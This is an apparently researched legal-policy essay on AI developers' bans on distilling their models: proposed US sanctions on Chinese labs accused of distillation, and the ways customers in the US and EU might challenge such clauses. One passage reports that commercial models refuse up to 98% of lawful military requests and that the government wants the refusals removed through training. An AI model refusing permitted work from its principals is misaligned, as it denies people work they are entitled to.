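Maldonado also worries that officials would probably rely on what AI companies told them when choosing names for the public list. She would require a public summary of the evidence for each name, even where the sources stay secret. Just Security argues that the assessments would themselves improve the evidence, because the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any one laboratory. But the government confidently answered that question in its September advisory, and its list of supposedly distilled models included several released too late for the claim to be true.

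Courts can also block a blacklisting if the evidence for it is weak. In January 2021 the Defense Department put Xiaomi on a list of Chinese military companies, which barred Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi sued, and two months later a federal judge suspended the ban because the evidence was weak. The department then stopped contesting the case. Xiaomi is now one of the laboratories that Anthropic accuses of distillation.

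A Canadian doctoral student who trains a small model on Gemini's answers breaks Google's general terms and arguably meets the bills' definition of an attacker. Officials are unlikely to pursue the student, but a university's lawyers might still advise against the project. Maldonado would add explicit protections for academic research, security testing and open-source development. She also wants the government to explain its own practice. The Defense Department wants models without usage restrictions that limit lawful military work, and commercial models can refuse up to 98% of relevant military requests, so there is pressure to remove the refusals through training. She considers this lawful when the government has properly bought the model, but thinks Congress should say so.

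Sanctions on Alibaba would make it risky for an American company to pay for its services. Just Security acknowledges that the sanctions would also raise hard questions for firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and suggests wind-down periods and general licences (standing permissions for particular kinds of dealings).

An exception in the 1977 Act may protect American users of the weights better than a licence would. The Act doesn't let the President restrict the import of "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Published weights seem to be informational material, though no court has ruled on the question. If they qualify, the sanctions would stop American companies from paying Alibaba or signing contracts with it, but not from downloading Qwen. That would protect the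 open-model ecosystem but leave the most important product of the alleged distillation freely available.

Sokhansanj doubts that sanctions would stop distillation. He wants CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to first measure whether distillation adds to dangerous abilities, whether it strips out safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models would help an attacker just as much. Just Security counters that waiting does harm and that private defences alone can't change the laboratories' incentives. But its case is weakened by research it cites, which found that copied abilities spread among Chinese laboratories through open weights and published techniques, channels that sanctions on particular companies can't easily block.

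### No blacklisting yet, and China's response

By mid-October 2026 the Commerce Department hadn't put any company on the Entity List for distillation, even though the White House had accused Moonshot of covertly using Anthropic's model to build Kimi K3. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reported the accusation in July. A month after mid-October, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to list companies for distillation in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Diplomacy may partly explain the lack of listings. The White House released its memorandum three weeks before President Trump's visit to China in May, and sanctions on a company like Alibaba would hurt trade far beyond AI.

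Two of the seven laboratories that Anthropic accuses were already on the Entity List for other reasons. The Commerce Department added SenseTime in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs, and Zhipu in January 2025 over military research. Anthropic says Zhipu used millions of exchanges with Claude in the summer of 2026. The Entity List restricts what American companies may send to Zhipu, which does little to stop a buyer that uses resellers and false names. A freeze on dealings would worry the resellers' banks and cloud providers more.

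China's Ministry of Commerce has rejected the accusations. Under its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, China can retaliate by freezing the assets of people and organisations that help to impose measures it considers discriminatory, and Chinese companies can sue firms that comply with those measures. American manufacturers with factories and customers in China have much more to lose from this than Anthropic and OpenAI, which don't sell their models there.

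Congress may not act in time to test any of this. The Senate Banking Committee has had the BLADE Act since August. In June, Huizenga tried a faster route by offering his whole bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The House passed its defence bill in July. The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved its own version, and the two chambers have to agree on one text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 15 November, Hansen was still asking Congress to pass the Model Theft Act. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and begin again in committee, though a unanimous vote and support from both parties would give them a good start.

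## Legal routes for contesting the restrictions

Congress is considering sanctions on foreign companies that break an anti-distillation clause, although no court has decided whether such a clause is valid. A customer who doubts that it is can train a model anyway, wait for the developer to sue, and argue pre-emption as a defence. Few investors would fund a company that took this risk. American and European law also offer several ways for a customer to challenge the clause before being sued.

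Suppose that Birch, the start-up with two million answers from Claude, is based in Oakland and hasn't started training yet.

### Asking for a declaration

Birch could ask a judge to declare that Anthropic's ban on training a rival is void. California's courts can rule on people's rights under a contract before anyone has broken it, and federal courts can often do the same. In *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007), the Supreme Court let a drug company challenge a patent while it was still paying royalties, because the company shouldn't have had to risk heavy damages to get a ruling.

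Birch would probably have to go to state court. Federal courts hear contract disputes between citizens of different states, but Birch and Anthropic are both Californian, and arguing that federal law displaces a contract claim doesn't normally make it a federal case. In either court, Birch would need a real dispute, not just a worry about the wording. It could write to Anthropic, describe the model it plans to train and ask for permission, and a refusal would probably be enough to establish a dispute.

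Anthropic could end the case by promising not to sue Birch for training its model. Nike once sued a small shoe company called Already over a trademark, and Already asked the court to cancel it. Nike then promised not to sue over Already's existing designs or similar ones, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held that there was nothing left to decide. If Anthropic made a similar promise to Birch, every other customer would still face the clause. Anthropic could also close Birch's account.

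Arbitration is the bigger obstacle. Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in 54.7% of the terms they studied, and OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to arbitrators. Under *Buckeye Check Cashing v. Cardegna* (2006), someone who argues that a contract is illegal, without separately challenging its arbitration clause, has to take the argument to the arbitrator. An arbitrator might well agree with Birch, but the decision would normally stay private and bind nobody else.

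Of the 47 sets of terms with an arbitration clause, 36 let people take certain disputes to court. The most common exception, found in 31 of the 36, is for small-claims courts, which are no use for contesting the restrictions. But 28 of the 36 exempt disputes over intellectual property, and Birch could argue that pre-emption is one of those, though this would be awkward because Birch's main point is that Anthropic has no intellectual property in the answers. ChatGPT's users have a simpler option, because OpenAI lets them opt out of arbitration within thirty days of opening an account or of a change in the terms. Opting out would be a sensible first step for anyone planning a test case.

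### Antitrust law

Antitrust law offers the largest award, since a company that wins recovers three times its losses plus its lawyers' fees. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and bars companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals. Customers and competitors can both sue, but they have to show harm to competition in a whole market, not just harm to Birch.

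Birch can't complain merely that Anthropic won't sell to it. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist usually has no duty to help its rivals. hiQ, which analysed public LinkedIn profiles, claimed that LinkedIn was breaking antitrust law by blocking it, but a federal judge rejected those claims in 2020. Henderson and Lemley think it is easier to attack a condition on a sale than a refusal to sell. Their best example is *Crowder v. LinkedIn*, where the plaintiffs alleged that LinkedIn gave better data access to companies that promised not to compete with it. In March 2024 the judge let the case go ahead, though at that stage he had to assume the allegations were true.

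Henderson and Lemley also compare the developers' clauses to non-compete agreements between rivals, which courts can condemn without a full inquiry. In *Palmer v. BRG* (1990), two companies selling bar exam courses agreed that one would stay out of Georgia, and the price of the other's course rose from $150 to more than $400. The comparison seems strained because one of those companies gave up a whole market, whereas Birch gives up one way of building a chatbot and gets Claude's answers in return. A judge would more likely apply the "rule of reason", weighing the restriction's harm to competition against its benefits.

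Birch would then need to show that Anthropic has market power. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of business spending on AI models at 40% by the end of 2025, against 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. US courts seldom find that a company with a 40% share has a monopoly. Customers also have alternatives. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, says there is an "80% chance" that a start-up seeking a16z's funding uses a Chinese open model.

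If sanctions deterred American companies from using Chinese models, Birch would have fewer alternatives and a stronger antitrust case. The same government policy that supports the developers' bans would then make those bans easier to challenge.

Birch could also point out that the three companies together have 88% of the market and all forbid customers to build rivals. Courts have sometimes considered the combined effect of similar contracts across an industry, mostly in cases about exclusive dealing. But similar terms don't prove that the companies agreed on them. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 four subscribers accused these four companies of an illegal agreement. Their complaint concerns a slowdown in AI development, not the terms of use.

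The subscribers also want to sue on behalf of other subscribers. This would spread the cost of an antitrust case, which needs expert economists and can cost millions of dollars. But 51.2% of the terms in Newman and Sawicki's sample forbid class actions. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Supreme Court enforced a class-action ban against small merchants even though proving the case would have cost each merchant far more than that merchant could win.

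### Copyright misuse

The defence of copyright misuse doesn't require proof of market power. *Lasercomb America Inc. v. Reynolds* (Sprouse, 1990) concerned software for designing the steel dies that cut cardboard boxes. Holiday Steel, a rival of Lasercomb, bought four copies, secretly made three more, and then sold a near-copy of the program as its own. Lasercomb's standard licence forbade customers to develop any die-making software of their own for 99 years. The Fourth Circuit held that Lasercomb was using its copyright to suppress independent work that copyright law allows, so it couldn't enforce the copyright against anyone until it stopped. Holiday Steel could use the defence even though it had never signed the licence. The court still held the defendants liable for fraud, so distillers who use false names may face fraud claims even if they can show copyright misuse.

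Birch can use this defence only if Anthropic sues for copyright infringement, and Anthropic probably has no copyright in Claude's answers. Anthropic's terms include an unusual assignment clause, which gives customers the rights in outputs only if they obey the terms. The defence might matter if Anthropic used this clause to claim that it still held the rights in Birch's two million answers.

Even then, Anthropic's clause is narrower than Lasercomb's. Lasercomb's customers couldn't write competing software at all, but Birch may build any chatbot it likes as long as it doesn't use Claude's help. The Ninth Circuit rejected a misuse defence for a similar reason in *Apple v. Psystar* (2011). Apple's licence tied its operating system to its own computers but didn't stop anybody from writing a different operating system.

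### California's rule on restraints of trade

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, a rule that dates from 1872, voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from a lawful trade or business. Courts have mostly used it to strike down non-compete clauses for employees and for people who sell their companies, according to Orrick's *The California Supreme Court Clarifies Section 16600 as Applied to Business Contracts* (2020). The rule could also help customers outside California contest the restrictions, because OpenAI and Anthropic choose California law in their standard American terms.

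Birch would win easily if courts read section 16600 literally, but California's Supreme Court declined to do that for contracts between businesses. Ixchel was developing a drug with Forward when Biogen, a larger company, settled a patent dispute with Forward and made Forward promise to end the partnership. Ixchel argued that the promise was automatically void. In *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc*, Liu held for the court in August 2020 that judges should apply a rule of reason. They ask "whether an agreement harms competition more than it helps", as the lawyers Clark and Levenson quote the test, and look at the business concerned, the restriction's effects and the reasons for it.

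The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Ixchel's claims in *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc* (2020). The new legal test also affected a dispute between Quidel and Beckman Coulter over a restriction on selling a competing heart-failure test. A trial judge had struck down the restriction without asking whether it was reasonable. According to the ruling on Justia, an appeals court had already disagreed with the judge, and the California Supreme Court put the case on hold until it had decided *Ixchel*.

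Birch would still have a decent argument. Anthropic's clause has no end date and applies everywhere, whereas even the states that enforce employees' non-compete clauses limit how long they last and what area they cover, as Henderson and Lemley point out. Anthropic would answer that without the clause it would sell less access or charge more for it, and that Birch can buy access from others or train on public text. Nobody has shown that distillation has reduced investment or counted the products that the bans have prevented.

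The words "to that extent" could help smaller companies more than Birch. A judge could void the clause for a start-up that trains a tax assistant on Claude's answers but leave it in force against a company building another general chatbot.

Individuals might have an even stronger case. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), California's Supreme Court struck down an accountant's non-compete clause without asking whether it was reasonable, and *Ixchel* left that rule in place for employees. A freelance programmer who uses Claude on a personal subscription isn't Anthropic's employee, but the clause in Anthropic's terms can limit how she earns her living much as a non-compete would. No court seems to have considered this argument.

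### Unfair-competition law and regulators

California also has a broad law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. If section 16600 voids a clause, using the clause could count as an unlawful practice. A private plaintiff can sue only if it has lost money or property, and it can get an injunction and its own money back but no damages. In disputes between competitors, "unfair" means roughly the kind of threat to competition that antitrust law targets, so Birch would still have to prove harm.

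A non-profit could be a better plaintiff than Birch. In 2023, California's Supreme Court held that the California Medical Association could sue the insurer Aetna because the association had diverted staff time to dealing with an Aetna policy. A group that helps researchers cope with anti-distillation clauses could try the same argument. If it had never opened an account with the developer, it would not have agreed to an arbitration clause. Non-profits including Public Citizen are already relying on California's unfair-practices laws in a much more ambitious case, which Tom's Guide covers in *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

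California's attorney general can sue under the same law without having lost anything, and customers' arbitration clauses don't bind the state. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair methods of competition nationwide. In its most relevant attempt, it banned most non-compete clauses for workers in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas blocked the ban and the agency abandoned its appeal in 2025. Newman and Sawicki wrote in August 2026 that the federal agencies' current leaders had started no antitrust case over generative AI. Those leaders are unlikely to bring their first such case over a clause that the NSA and the FBI want developers to enforce.

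### Europe: *SAS* and *Ryanair*

Some EU laws give customers rights that no contract can remove. One, from the Software Directive, is the right to study how a program works. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied it in 2012 in *SAS Institute v. World Programming*, the European side of the dispute over SAS's learning edition. The Court held that SAS couldn't use its licence to stop World Programming from studying the program, and that copyright protects a program's code but not what the program does.

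Three years later, the Court reached a different result in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation*. PR Aviation ran a Dutch website that compared air fares. It collected Ryanair's prices from the airline's site after ticking a box to accept terms that forbade this. The Dutch courts had found that neither copyright nor the EU's database right protected Ryanair's data. PR Aviation argued that the Database Directive gives lawful users rights that a contract can't take away. The Court held that the directive gives those rights only for databases it protects. Ryanair's database was unprotected, so the directive didn't limit Ryanair's contract, though national law still could.

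The outcome looks backwards, because owning less let Ryanair restrict its customers more. The case is also the better fit for a closed model, because an API customer receives only text that probably nobody owns, with no copy of a program to study.

*SAS* fits open-weight models better because a user who downloads one has a copy and can study how it behaves. If the licence forbade training another model on its outputs, the user could argue that the term is void, as SAS's was. One weakness in this argument is that no court has decided whether the weights are a program, though the software that runs them is. Another is that World Programming's engineers wrote their own code after working out what SAS's program did, whereas a distiller trains a model directly on the answers.

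Universities face a version of the *Ryanair* problem. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets research organisations copy material they can lawfully access to mine it for patterns, and makes contract terms that forbid this unenforceable. But this is an exception to copyright and related rights, so it doesn't override terms covering material that no such right protects. A European university therefore has a firmer right to mine a publisher's copyrighted journals than to mine Claude's unowned answers.

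### The Data Act and unfair terms

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, comes closest to filling this gap. It protects businesses against unfair terms that other businesses impose on access to data and its use. Such a term isn't binding if it "grossly deviates from good commercial practice". The Act also lists terms that are presumed unfair, including one that prevents a business from using data it "provided or generated" during the contract, or from getting adequate value out of it.

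A customer could argue that it generated Claude's answers by writing the prompts, and that Anthropic accepts this by assigning the customer the rights to those answers. Anthropic would argue that Claude generated them, that the customer can use them for nearly any purpose, and that the Act was written for data from machines such as tractors and factory equipment. The Act's definition of data is broad enough to support either reading.

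Developers have a better argument elsewhere in the Act. When the owner of a connected machine obtains its data from the manufacturer, the Act forbids the owner to develop a competing machine with it, so it would be odd to call a similar ban in a developer's terms a gross deviation from good practice. A customer could reply that the Act's ban covers only competing machines, while some developers' terms forbid training any model. That makes Google's general terms easier to challenge than Anthropic's commercial ones.

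The protection applies only if the customer tried to negotiate the term and couldn't change it, so an email asking for an exception may decide the case. Most contracts from before September 2025 aren't covered until September 2027, and some won't be covered even then.

The Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 removes contract terms that create a significant imbalance against consumers. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* calls it debatable whether Anthropic's clauses qualify. The directive would cover a hobbyist with a Claude subscription, but not someone who trains a model for business.

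### Dominance in Europe and the Digital Markets Act

EU competition law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. The Court of Justice presumes dominance at a market share of 50% and has found it at just above 40%, so Anthropic or OpenAI could count as dominant at a lower share than in the United States. The EU is also more willing to make companies deal with rivals. Google refused to let an Italian app for finding electric-car chargers run on Android Auto, its system for car screens. In February 2025, the Court held that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the app could survive without Android Auto, because Google had designed the system for outside developers to use.

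AI developers designed their APIs for outsiders too. A French company could argue that Anthropic can't open Claude to every business except its competitors. But Google's case was about running an app, and the Court may be less willing to make a company help train a model that could replace its own.

An argument about coding tools would be stronger. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* describes how Anthropic stopped people in February 2026 from using cheap Claude subscriptions with outside tools such as OpenCode. These users had to switch to Claude Code or pay API prices. If Anthropic were dominant, it would appear to be using its model to favour its own product.

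A complaint to a competition authority costs much less than a lawsuit, and authorities can move quickly. In December 2025, Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend WhatsApp terms that shut out rival AI chatbots while it investigated. However, WhatsApp has a much firmer hold on Italian messaging than any developer has on AI.

The Digital Markets Act applies without proof of harm, but only to companies that the European Commission has named as "gatekeepers", and only for particular services. The Commission named Google in 2023 for services such as Search and Android, not for its Gemini models. The Act's list of services doesn't mention language models, though a chatbot might count as a virtual assistant or a search engine. The IPKat post mentions the Act's duty to make operating systems and assistants work with other companies' products. That duty would help a company that wants to connect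 a tool to a model, but it doesn't give anyone a right to train on the model's answers. The closest the Act comes to such a right is requiring Google to share search data with rival search engines on fair terms.

### Why there is no test case

Developers have reasons to avoid court whichever way a judge rules. If Anthropic sued Birch and lost on pre-emption, its clause would be unenforceable against other customers as well. If it won, websites could cite the ruling to enforce their own bans on AI training. Henderson and Lemley think that companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain if copyright law displaced most restrictions on scraping, which may be why YouTube hasn't sued the AI companies that collect its videos.

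Customers risk losing access, and Brookings lists three cases in which Anthropic cut off a competitor. In 2025 it ended access for Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy. Anthropic's chief science officer said that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI, which had been comparing Claude with its own models before launching GPT-5, and in January 2026 it blocked xAI. OpenAI and xAI can fall back on their own models, but a start-up whose product runs on Claude could lose its business before a court considered its complaint.

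The companies that could afford to bring the case have little reason to do so. Google and OpenAI would be challenging a clause they use themselves, and a Chinese laboratory would have to disclose its training records to an American court. A small distiller that nobody has noticed has even less reason to write to Anthropic and ask whether it may continue.

People also take the terms more seriously than the law may require. Henderson and Lemley say AI companies have threatened researchers who published results the companies disliked, accusing them of distillation. A news report said that a well-known researcher left Google because the company had trained on text from GPT-4, though he soon came back. The law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan has found that people feel bound by contracts even when a court wouldn't enforce them. Developers can therefore get most of what they want from the clause without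 testing it in court.

### A Californian start-up and a German university

Birch's best plan is to ask for permission, get a refusal and seek a declaration that copyright law displaces the clause, with section 16600 as a second ground. It will probably have to make both arguments to an arbitrator, and its chances look no better than even. Most American courts let contract claims like Anthropic's go ahead, and nobody knows how a judge would weigh the clause under *Ixchel*.

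Suppose a university in Leipzig wants to train a small model on Gemini's answers, measure what it learns and publish the weights. If the researchers use the Gemini app, Google's general terms forbid this outright. They could switch to the API, whose 2024 terms forbade only competing models, and argue that a research model doesn't compete. If Google disagreed, the university could rely on German law, which lets courts strike out standard terms that unreasonably disadvantage the other side. This protection covers public bodies and businesses as well as consumers, and the *Ryanair* ruling left such national rules in place. Google's European terms generally apply the law of the user's country, so the university could probably sue in Germany. It could also invoke the Data Act if a university counts as a business when it does research.

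| Prospects | Birch, Oakland | University, Leipzig |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Declaration that copyright law displaces the clause | German law on standard terms |
| Fair | Section 16600 | Data Act |
| Slim | Unfair-competition suit by a non-profit | Complaint to a competition authority |
| Poor | Antitrust suit | Research right to mine data |
| Only in special cases | Copyright misuse, if Anthropic claims copyright | *SAS*, if the model has open weights; the Digital Markets Act, if the Commission names Gemini |

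The university is better placed, because its project does Google little harm and a German judge can look at the clause directly. The researchers could also get most of their results more easily, without a legal dispute, by using one of the many open-weight models whose licences allow training on their outputs. Birch can do this too, but its customers may care that the teacher model wasn't Claude.

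### What legislatures could do

British copyright law offers a precedent for a research exemption. Since 2014 it has let people copy works that they can lawfully read in order to analyse them by computer for non-commercial research, and contracts can't override that right. An exemption for distillation would also need to cover text that nobody owns, because *Ryanair* showed that contracts can otherwise restrict its use. The exemption could require researchers to use their real names and keep their requests to a reasonable volume. Developers would still worry that a company might have a friendly university distill a model under the exemption, then use the published weights commercially. A legislature could address that concern by limiting the size of the student model or the number of answers researchers may collect.

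A broader law could void anti-distillation clauses for all honest paying customers, which is the core of the reciprocity proposal, or it could limit how long the clauses last. A ban that expired a year after the customer received each answer would last longer than American models' lead over Chinese ones, which Anthropic estimates at six to nine months. It would also free a large stock of older answers for research and small companies. Developers would object, correctly, that a year-old answer can still teach a weak model a lot, but by then they would have had a year to sell something better.

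Voiding a clause may not be enough, because companies can leave it in their terms and customers may still believe it is binding. Newman and Sawicki therefore suggest penalties for companies that include many unenforceable terms. California has taken a similar approach to employment contracts, making it unlawful to include a void non-compete clause and requiring employers to tell affected workers by February 2024 that their old clauses were void. Newman and Sawicki also want lawmakers to void other one-sided terms. A 2025 Senate bill would do this for arbitration clauses and class-action bans, but only in lawsuits over the misuse of people's data. Extending it to disputes about AI terms would let a judge finally rule on the distillation ban.

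Brookings prefers a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, which researchers at Vanderbilt University proposed. It would protect a company like Windsurf, because Anthropic couldn't cut off one coding tool while serving others on the same terms. It would do less for Birch, since Anthropic could impose the same restrictions on all would-be rivals.

Henderson and Lemley would have legislatures decide directly which uses of AI are harmful, because voters can at least influence a statute. California instead relies partly on private terms, since its transparency law depends on developers' licences to keep watermarks in place. The Model Theft Act would go much further by letting a developer's terms determine which foreign companies risk sanctions. If Congress voided those terms for honest customers, the bill would reach only companies that evade access controls or lie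 about who they are. It would not reach a British start-up that paid for Claude under its own name, for example.
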